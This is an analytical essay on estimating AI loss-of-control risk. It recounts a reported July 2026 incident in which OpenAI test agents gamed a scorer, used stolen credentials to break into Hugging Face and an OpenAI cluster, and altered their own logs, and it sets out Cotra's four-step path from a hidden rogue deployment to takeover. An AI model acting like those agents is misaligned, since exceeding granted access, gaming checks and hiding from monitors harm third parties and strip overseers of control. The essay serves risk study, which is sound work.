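In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2017), the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo treats history as only one of the ways events could have gone. For each past event, the analyst asks what disturbance might have turned it into a disaster and how likely that disturbance was. This produces a list of alternative losses, each with a probability. A record of ten events might yield a hundred possible ones, some worse than anything that has happened.

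One of Woo's examples is a wildfire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay in October 1991. Firefighters were bringing it under control by nightfall, but a new ignition the next morning spread quickly in a hot, dry wind. The fire killed 25 people, destroyed more than 3,800 homes and cost insurers $2.7 billion. Crews contained it only when the wind changed. Decades of weather records allow an estimate of how long such a wind lasts. Woo puts the chance that it would have blown for another half-day at a few percent, in which case the loss could have been far greater.

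An insurer could turn this into a small table. In this example, the chance of a longer wind is 3%, in line with Woo's estimate. The other probabilities and the alternative losses are invented.

| Version of the fire | Probability | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| The wind lasts another half-day | 3% | $10 billion |
| The wind changes when it did | 87% | $2.7 billion |
| The wind changes earlier | 10% | $1 billion |

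The average loss is about $2.75 billion, barely more than the actual $2.7 billion, but the table also shows how likely more extreme losses are. If the insurer's records cover 50 years and contain one such fire, they include no loss above $2.7 billion, yet the table implies about a 0.06% chance of a $10 billion fire each year.

The better version belongs in the table too. Without it, the average would rise to about $2.92 billion, because the insurer would have considered only ways the fire could have been worse. Downward counterfactuals are useful for finding dangers, but a list of only those overstates the average risk.

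The versions also share a single starting point. A hundred versions of one fire contain much less information than a hundred fires, since a mistake about how fires spread would affect every version.

Some of Woo's probabilities are based on judgement. In December 1994, hijackers planned to crash a passenger jet into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane in time because an informant had revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more, which is a reasonable judgement. Most of the probabilities in an AI incident are closer to this kind of estimate than to the wind probabilities, which are based on decades of data.

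### Choosing which facts to change

Almost any detail of an incident could have been different, so analysts need rules for choosing. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, an essay first published in 1996, propose six tests for a good counterfactual:

- It states exactly what changes and what outcome follows.
- The steps between the change and the outcome are compatible with the change and with one another.
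- It alters as few known facts as possible.
- It agrees with well-established theories.
- It agrees with well-established statistics.
- It has implications that someone can check against other evidence.

A near miss described by Lloyd's does well on these tests. In July 2017, the pilot of an Air Canada flight mistook a taxiway at San Francisco airport for the runway. Four fully loaded planes were waiting on the taxiway, and the Air Canada plane was about 30 metres above the ground when air traffic control ordered it to climb. According to a reconstruction, a delay of five more seconds would have caused a collision with the third plane. The analyst has to change only those five seconds and can work out what follows from the physics of flight.

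Counterfactuals about AI incidents usually do worse on the tests of theory and statistics, because researchers know so little about how agents behave in unusual conditions. The third test, how much the analyst must change the facts, is still useful. An analyst could imagine the agents in the July attack running for two more days by changing very little, but to imagine that they wanted to destroy Hugging Face, the analyst would have to discard hundreds of records in which they reasoned about something else.

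### How imagining details inflates probabilities

A counterfactual can pass all six tests and still mislead its author. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2017, first published in 2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists in world politics how close history had come to taking another course. In one experiment, on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some specialists judged the overall chance of a more violent ending, while others first divided it into particular kinds of violent ending. The second group gave violence a higher probability, although both groups were judging the same set of possibilities.

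Analysts of an AI incident could easily make the same mistake. An analyst might at first put the chance of the July attack becoming a crisis at 5%. After spending a week writing six detailed paths to a crisis, the same analyst might give each path 3%, for a total of 18%. The analyst may have found a path they had overlooked, but the total would probably have risen even if they had not.

Tetlock and Lebow also found the opposite error: specialists who were strongly committed to a general theory, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to deny that an outcome their theory explained had been a close call. Someone who is certain that AI agents only try to raise their test scores might dismiss every worse version of the July attack for the same reason.

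As a precaution, analysts could estimate the total before writing any scenarios and justify any later increase with new evidence. They could also spend as much time on versions that end well as on those that end badly.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

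Two accounts of what followed appeared in late August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period. The table combines both accounts.

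| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the tests can continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the store down; staff find that agents had gained administrator rights and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents set up new message boards in the rebuilt store |
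| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that others had left exposed on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | Other agents take control of a group of OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI notices |
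| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and together they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Once one agent had found a way in, the others followed quickly, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

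Most of the agents had run into tasks they could not do. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from this group. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't rely on it, because a paper they had read led them to expect an automated scorer to check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

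In fact, OpenAI was not using such a check. If the agents had known this, they could have submitted their answers on 9 July and would have had little reason to attack anyone. This upward counterfactual changes only one mistaken belief, and it suggests that the attack was far from inevitable even after the message board existed.

The agents that OpenAI caught on 19 July had not taken part in the attack. They ran on a different internal model, found keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained control of a cluster (a group of computers managed as one system).

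80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the harm to Hugging Face as limited. The company needed an emergency response, but neither its systems nor its customers suffered major damage. The article suggests that a target with weaker security might have fared much worse.

### If the agents had hidden from people

The agents tried hard to fool the automated scorer and often thought about how to get past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid human attention, and that reasoning was weak. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained altered entries, and all the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

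The agents expected a check because they had read about one in a paper. If the paper had described human reviewers instead, the same agents might well have tried to deceive those reviewers. This counterfactual changes one document and keeps the agents' aims and abilities the same.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that such agents could have read staff messages to learn whether anyone had noticed them, and then decided how active to be. She doesn't think this would obviously have been harder than the projects the agents did carry out.

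Escaping notice may have been harder for a group of this size, however. A scorer reads a record once, whereas staff can notice an odd bill, a slow service or a complaint from another company. Hundreds of agents would all have had to stay quiet, and these agents were not especially disciplined. Some ignored instructions on the board to leave shared systems alone, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which was often explicit about cheating. It is unknown whether they would have learned to disguise it if they had expected people to read it.

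Successful concealment would also damage the evidence that counterfactual analysis depends on. Platformer warns that future agents might make it difficult or impossible for people to reconstruct an incident like this one. The investigators already had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

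### If people had noticed later

OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so an even later discovery would have made no difference to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own response mattered more. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, and one of the later improvements listed in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is that a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

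A delay inside OpenAI on 19 July could have been much more harmful, because agents then controlled one of the company's clusters. Such a delay is easy to imagine because on 27 June staff had looked into an alert, traced it to the same kind of test, found that agents were using a message board, and decided not to stop them. If staff had made the same decision on 19 July, the agents would have kept their access for longer, though nobody knows what they would have done with it.

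Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. A modeller should therefore not assume that a larger group of agents is more likely to include one that would alert a human.

*Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people were lucky to discover the incident, partly because Hugging Face went public. This seems only half right, because the alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring, not from Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. The failure of either company's efforts might therefore only have delayed the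 discovery. The argument is stronger for the earlier events, since agents had been leaving each other notes since May and the leaders of OpenAI's incident response had not learned the significance of this by early July.

OpenAI offers an upward counterfactual of its own. It says that if its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running in July, the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly. But OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already understood, and the decision of 27 June shows that an alert does not always lead to action. The company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses this weakness more directly than better detection would.

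### If the agents had run for longer

On 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators think that some outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. As with the wind in 1991, much of the danger passed for a reason that had nothing to do with the people trying to stop it. Woo could estimate the wind's behaviour from weather records, but we cannot make a comparable estimate of how likely the agents were to carry on until someone explains why they stopped.

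There is some evidence that extra time makes agents more dangerous. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much reasoning they could do, and found that those with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. Since OpenAI set the limits, this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to run for different times. The agents with higher limits may have joined more often only because longer runs gave them more chances to come across the board, but the reason hardly matters for a forecast. In the Tencent epidemic model, too, an agent that stays affected for longer has more time to affect others.

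With more time, the agents would not necessarily have done more harm to Hugging Face. By 12 July, they had found nothing there that explained the scorer, and one of their main organisers seemed to have lost interest. The agents still running returned to OpenAI's software store and gained administrator rights over it on 13 July. If the others had kept running too, the most likely result might have been something like the events of 19 July, only sooner.

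The message board also made a single agent's lifespan less important. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and far more time left. The second agent then organised hundreds of others. Ten days later, agents that had had no contact with either of them were using keys from the same store. A modeller who assumes that an agent's influence ends at its time limit would underestimate how long such a group can continue.

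### If the models had been more capable

The attack did not require an exceptionally large model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model the other agents used. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and these traits may have mattered as much as its technical skill.

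The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July were a newer model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next public model. They got further into the company's own systems than the earlier agents had, but they started with keys that others had stolen for them. One day's events are not enough to separate the effect of greater ability from the effect of this head start.

Cotra forecast on the podcast that agents would quite likely be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months, if they could not already, unless companies greatly improved their security. Those six months have not yet passed, and the condition matters because OpenAI has since removed the software store from these tests, restricted network access, and begun using its own models to search for weaknesses. More capable models can help defenders as well as intruders, so an analyst who upgrades the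 agents but leaves the July defences unchanged is not describing current conditions.

The four changes would also tend to occur together. More capable agents would probably hide better, so people would notice them later and they would run for longer. Because the changes share a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of all four occurring.

### Cotra's path from the attack to a takeover

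The best-known judgement of the attack's seriousness comes from Cotra, who writes in an essay quoted by Platformer that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra is comparing the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a typical case involved one agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass.

With this figure, Cotra is judging how much further the agents' cooperation, ambition and deception would have to go, not forecasting that a takeover is more likely than not. A short remaining distance doesn't imply a high probability, because the remaining steps can be easy or almost impossible. If two steps remained, the chance of completing the path would be 25% if each step had a 50% chance, but 1 in 10,000 if each had a 1% chance.

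Cotra describes the remaining steps in the essay and the Dwarkesh Podcast interview:

1. Agents start running further agents inside an AI company without any person knowing. There might be 100 of them, or 10,000.
2. This rogue deployment interferes with the systems that could reveal it. It also recruits new models as the company trains them, perhaps by tampering with their training data.
3. The company hands more and more of its research to AI systems, including the compromised ones, until they control how it develops AI.
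4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the company's systems, which puts real power within the agents' reach.

Unusually, this argument does not assume that the agents start with the goal of gaining power. The agents in the July attack were trying to pass a test, and they kept looking for general resources, such as credentials and internet access, that would help with any task. Cotra argues that a hidden group of helpers, free of time limits, would have been the most useful resource. The agents apparently lacked the permissions to create such a group during the period the investigators studied, but the agents of 19 July may have had them.

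### Objections to Cotra's argument

One view in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread is that the incident is a textbook example of an AI trying to succeed at its task in unintended ways. There is good evidence for this. A classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hours showed interest in the scorer. On 19 July, an agent that controlled a cluster used its access to take over part of its own test, and OpenAI's timeline records a completed task three minutes before staff began to stop the runs. If agents are pursuing only a score, they might abandon any wider project once they have it.

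Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain by a desire to pass the test. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others. One agreed to do this with a great deal of time left, but it had already concluded that its own chances were close to zero, so it may have thought it had little to lose. Another agent, which had invented one of these experiments, backed out when its own turn came because the risk to its score was too high. OpenAI's training had also rewarded collaboration. The evidence suggests that the agents had mixed motives, and a strong desire to pass the test could explain most of their behaviour.

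This is compatible with Cotra's argument, because a rogue deployment would be useful even to agents whose only goal was to pass the test. The second step is harder to support, because the deployment has to preserve itself and recruit successors over months. A group that formed to beat a test would need some reason to continue after the test was over. Cotra suggests that it might evolve one, since groups that happened to preserve themselves would be the ones that lasted, but no one has observed this.

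Others object that OpenAI had neglected basic isolation, which the UN panel called the immediate lesson of the attack. Thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately could all write to one shared store, and some of the tests had deliberately reduced safeguards. A properly sealed network would probably have prevented the attack, which is a good reason to think that careful companies can make the first steps of such a crisis much rarer. It is less reassuring about the rest of Cotra's path, where agents need access to a company's systems to do its real work. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws, so they did more than take advantage of poor isolation.

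OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. But its timeline suggests that this combination was not so rare inside OpenAI. Agents had improvised message boards in May and June, and they created new ones within two days of the store's reconstruction. The behaviour seems to have been likely under those conditions, but the incident doesn't show how often they occur in other companies or in ordinary use.

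The most serious gap is that the seven questions OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The transcripts contain conflicting hints. One agent wanted to email a researcher from a hijacked account to ask for data, put the idea to the board, and dropped it when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Yet many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. An analyst who imagines a much more harmful version of the July incident has to assume that the agents would have abandoned this restraint, and so far there is little evidence about when they would.

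### Which links of the chain the attack supports

The attack gives very uneven support to the five-step chain.

| Step | Evidence from the attack | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start a rogue deployment | Agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI had launched every agent itself | Partial |
| The deployment goes undetected | Agents used the new message boards for 11 days before OpenAI recognised the problem | Strong |
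| It gains further access | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and others later took over an OpenAI cluster | Strong |
| The response fails | OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, and new agents were misusing it two days later | Weak |
| People cannot restore control | None | None |

The evidence for the fourth step is weak because the agents that returned on 8 July had not survived a shutdown, but had been started by OpenAI when it resumed the tests. Later responses worked, though not always easily. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Hugging Face's technical report describes self-restarting programs on 11 machines, which forced the company to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return.

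Modellers can therefore treat the second and third steps as things that have happened to a leading AI company rather than as speculation. For the last two steps, they still depend on imagined versions of the incident, which carry the risks that Tetlock and Lebow found.

Unlike historians and insurers, researchers can rerun parts of this event. In a sealed copy of the test, they could change one condition at a time by telling agents that people will read the records, extending the time limits, or providing a way to report other agents. OpenAI has already tried something similar and found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that its public products use. The model behind most of the attack may be harder to study, because OpenAI has restricted access to it and told the investigators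 that even its own researchers could not use it.

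## What can statistics infer from no crises or very few?

Counterfactual analysis makes up for the lack of crises with imagined ones. Statisticians can also learn from the lack, because a period without a crisis is evidence against any crisis rate high enough that one would probably have occurred.

### The rule of three

Suppose crises happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

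e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

Under the rule of three, if none of n patients has had a disastrous complication, the 95% upper bound on the risk per patient is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had such a complication.

If capable AI agents have been in use for about three years without a crisis, the upper bound on the rate is about one crisis a year. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, so the record so far rules out very little. It would take about 30 years without a crisis to rule out a rate of one every ten years, and about 300 to rule out one every hundred years.

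Treating an upper bound as an estimate can be dangerous even when it looks cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening test for rare disorders that had given about 13,000 correct negative results when the newborn daughter of one of the three tested positive. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate would have implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate implied 5.3%. A security team could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms and then dismissing a real alarm.

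### How the prior decides the answer

To get an estimate instead of a bound, an analyst needs a prior, a view of how likely each possible rate was before seeing the evidence. With so little evidence, the prior largely determines the estimate.

Laplace's rule of succession is the best-known method. After s crises in n years, it gives the chance of a crisis next year as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), as if people had already seen one year with a crisis and one without. After three years without a crisis, this is 1/5, or 20%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds only half a year of each kind, which gives 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

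Both are beta priors, which add *a* imaginary years with a crisis and *b* without one. The chance of a crisis next year is (a + s) ÷ (a + b + n). The table compares the two standard priors with two invented ones that start at 1%. The "loose" one has the weight of 10 imaginary years, and the "firm" one has the weight of 100.

| Prior | Chance before any evidence | After three clean years | If a crisis then occurs in year four |
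|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 50% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Loose 1% (a = 0.1, b = 9.9) | 1% | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Firm 1% (a = 1, b = 99) | 1% | 0.97% | 1.9% |

A single crisis would bring the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates close together. The loose and firm estimates are almost equal before a crisis, but one crisis would multiply the loose estimate by about ten and only double the firm one. Two analysts who agree today that the risk is about 1% a year could therefore disagree sharply after the first crisis. A crisis would also change how companies and governments behaved, which none of these formulas accounts for.

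Winkler and colleagues argue that the Laplace and Jeffreys priors, which statisticians often call "noninformative", are informative when no events have occurred. Both put half their weight on rates above 50%, which few people would consider reasonable for a rare disaster. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because it initially gives them a 50% chance.

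Laplace's rule also gives different answers for different units of time. Before any data, it puts the chance of a crisis in the first year at 50% if the analyst counts in years, 92% in months and 99.7% in days. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction that gives the same answer in any unit. After three years without a crisis, it puts the chance of one in the fourth year at 25%. This fixes the inconsistency, but the 25% still comes mostly from the formula.

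### Ten near misses that stopped short

The same reasoning applies to the escalation probability. Suppose ten comparable near misses have occurred and none became a crisis. If each had an independent probability p of escalating, the chance of this record is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting it to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* explains that medical researchers use this exact formula for small trials because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases. Here the rule of three would give 30%. A uniform prior, which underlies Laplace's rule, gives a bound of 24%, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 17%.

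If near misses arrive ten times a year, as in the example used for precursor analysis, an escalation probability of 26% would mean 2.6 crises a year, an even weaker bound than the one from three years without a crisis. Reducing the bound on the escalation probability to 1% would take 299 near misses without a crisis, and having that many would itself be undesirable.

### Why these bounds are too optimistic for AI

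The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but the number of agents has grown quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies ran agents for 1 million hours in the first year, 10 million in the second and 100 million in the third. Three years without a crisis would then mean 111 million agent-hours without one, giving an upper bound of 3/111, or 0.027 crises per million hours. If use grows tenfold again, to a billion agent-hours in the fourth year, up to 27 crises that year would be compatible with the record, compared with one when the bound is calculated in years.

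This calculation still assumes that an hour of agent activity is as dangerous in the fourth year as in the first. More capable agents could make it more dangerous and better safeguards could make it less so, but an analyst has no good reason to assume that these changes cancel out. If the danger increases, data from the earlier hours would not set an upper limit on the new rate.

Shared causes, like the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four serious incidents, also reduce the amount of evidence. If ten near misses amounted to four independent cases, the upper bound on the escalation probability would rise from 26% to 53%.

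The upper bound that developers can infer from their test results depends on whether they count tasks or individual tries. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results at or near zero from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each of which the model could try 30 times. If a model fails all 100 dangerous tasks in a test, with 30 tries at each, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3% per task, or 0.1% per try if all 3,000 tries are independent. The tries are probably not independent, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason.

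The right unit can also depend on what an agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with several milestones that an agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone in turn and see whether it can pass. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task in 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

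The difference is so large because an agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, whereas one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. With 100 attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, the first agent finishes about one time in a million and the second about one time in 55. The July attack was closer to the second case, because agents left notes and stolen keys for others to use.

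Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent's success rates in the tests are at least as high as any it could achieve in real use, whatever has happened before. They cannot check this assumption with their tests, and a hidden common cause like those linking the steps of a chain would make it false.

Testers may worry most about failures they have not thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals belong to species nobody has recorded. The classic method uses the number of types seen exactly once. If 1,000 test runs include 12 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on this chance. A developer can check the bound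 after every run and stop testing when it is low enough, which would make an ordinary bound unreliable.

They tried the method on records of real coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than simpler alternatives. The basic version assumes that future tasks will come from the same mixture as the test tasks. An extended version allows a different mixture, but the developer must know how the two mixtures differ. A developer about to give agents new tools, or to run them in much larger groups, would not know that.

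### Choosing a reference class

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a version of Laplace's rule in which the analyst can replace the 50% starting point with a more sensible probability for the first year. If that probability is 1 in N, the chance of the event in the next year, after n years without it, is 1 in (N + n). The firm prior in the table uses N = 100.

The method was designed to forecast when AI will match human abilities. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the same post, one reader calls it useless because there is no clear "first trial". The reply is that the answer depends mostly on the first-year probability and the reference classes behind it. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it makes choosing the reference classes the hard part.

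A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest a base rate. At least two reference classes are defensible for a loss-of-control crisis.

One reference class is computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In the 38 years after the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, at least four spread around the world: ILOVEYOU, Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry. That is about one a decade, or 10% a year. Worms resemble rogue agents in how they spread and how hard it is to find every copy. Ordinary incident response ended most of the damage, so the rate of crises is probably lower. On the other hand, worms could not think of a new plan when defenders blocked the old one, as rogue agents might.

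The other reference class is nuclear war between armed rivals. None has occurred in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, so Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 1/79, or about 1.3%. This class matches the severity of the worst loss-of-control scenarios and the attention governments would give them. It matches the cause poorly, because a few leaders control nuclear weapons and each has strong reasons not to use them, whereas thousands of people can start an AI agent.

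The worm class gives a rate about eight times as high as the nuclear one, and the absence of crises so far is only weak evidence for the lower rate. An analyst who initially trusted both equally would have estimated about 5.7% a year, and three years without a crisis would reduce this only to about 5.0%. The analyst would learn more by working out which features of each class matter, such as whether agents can survive an organised attempt to remove them.

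### Could our own survival mislead us?

Some crises might leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring. ("Anthropic" here means "related to the existence of observers" and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

In a simple example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would miss 500 and strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of the planets it struck. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or about 9%, would have had the catastrophe. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

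The bias grows as survival becomes less likely. If nobody could survive a catastrophe, nobody would find one in their history, however common such catastrophes were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should in that case put no confidence in estimates based on the historical record. They therefore reject an argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived more violent natural collisions for billions of years.

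The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories, but shows that a second effect cancels this one, because long survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare.

Suppose people on a planet have records of 11 periods with one catastrophe, which they survived. If the chance of catastrophe per period is 1/11, the probability of one catastrophe and ten quiet periods, in that order, is about 0.035. If the chance is 1/2, it is about 0.0005. The record is therefore about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. They had only a 10% chance of surviving the catastrophe, but this multiplies both probabilities by 0.1 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so they have no reason to raise their estimate 5.5-fold, from 1/11 to 1/2.

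Thomas compares the survivors on Earth with a Martian who watches from safety and could have seen Earth destroyed. Both have the same record, so it is hard to see why they should draw different conclusions from it, even though the survivors could not have seen any other outcome.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about Russian roulette. Suppose you pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, because people who keep their gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch almost never do. The post finds that the anthropic shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and people count themselves as a random sample of observers at exactly the same point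 in their planet's history, which is a very particular assumption. One commenter defended the effect by treating survival as given, but later withdrew the argument.

These objections seem right, although Thomas admits that they depend partly on disputed questions about how people should reason about their own place in the world. They also affect an attempt to avoid the bias in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), which used the Earth's relatively late formation to estimate how often cosmic disasters destroy planets. By Thomas's account, this method implies an average gap of at least 2.5 billion years between disasters. Thomas gets at least 4.5 billion just by applying the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years without such a disaster here.

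Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it matters for few loss-of-control outcomes. It could apply to human extinction, the result in four of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues assessed, and more weakly to a collapse that killed most people. It could not apply to a ruined power grid, a permanent rogue deployment or a loss of political power, because people would still be there to notice. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about asteroids and supervolcanoes, and say that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers that humans create. For AI-caused extinction, the shadow would at worst cancel the bound of one event a year, which was almost useless anyway.

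A more ordinary kind of selection bias is a bigger concern. Thomas describes someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, who learns nothing from the catch about the number of small fish. Similarly, if monitoring misses well-hidden agents, a clean record doesn't show how many there are, whatever one thinks about observer selection.

### When the largest losses dominate

The analysis so far has counted each crisis as one event, but crises could differ enormously in size. Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large ones make up much of the total. Earthquake damage is heavy-tailed, but human height is not, since no one is a hundred times as tall as average.

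A power law is the usual example. If *m* is the smallest loss in the record, the probability that an incident costs more than x is:

(m ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Suppose α is 1 and the smallest recorded loss is $1 million. One incident in 10 then costs more than $10 million, one in 100 more than $100 million, and so on. If losses cannot exceed $550 trillion, the top of the scale that Stix and colleagues used, half of the expected damage comes from incidents above about $23 billion. Only about 1 incident in 23,000 is that large, so a database of 1,000 incidents would have a 96% chance of containing none. An analyst who averaged the losses in that database would probably underestimate the true average considerably.

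Nobody knows whether AI losses follow a power law, and even if they do, data from small incidents would not determine its exponent, α, precisely. With 100 recorded losses and an estimate of 1 for α, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. The chance that an incident costs more than $1 trillion would then be anywhere from 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 16 million.

Taleb (2012), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, argues that such uncertainty should itself raise the estimated probability of extreme events. In one example, losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the chance of exceeding 6 is about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, its average is still 1.5, but the chance is about seven times as high, because the wider curve raises it far more than the narrower one lowers it. An analyst who is unsure of the spread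 should therefore not simply use the middle value. This result concerns forecasting errors and provides no evidence that AI losses are heavy-tailed.

Extending any curve from small losses to large ones also assumes that both have the same causes. If cooperating agents have a population threshold, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, hundreds of incidents with small groups could all do little harm without showing how much a large group would do. Li and colleagues' method doesn't help either, since it bounds how often new kinds of failure occur but not how much harm they do.

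The reason a small incident stayed small may be more informative than its cost. Analysts should probably worry more about an agent that did $10,000 of damage and stopped only because a volunteer became suspicious than about a $10 million failure that could never have spread beyond one machine.

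## Can expert judgement replace missing data, and how can the models be tested?

People can always estimate a value for a step that nobody has observed. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for making such estimates more careful and easier to check. It has long been used in nuclear safety. For example, an American assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, used estimates from several hundred experts.

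### How structured elicitation works

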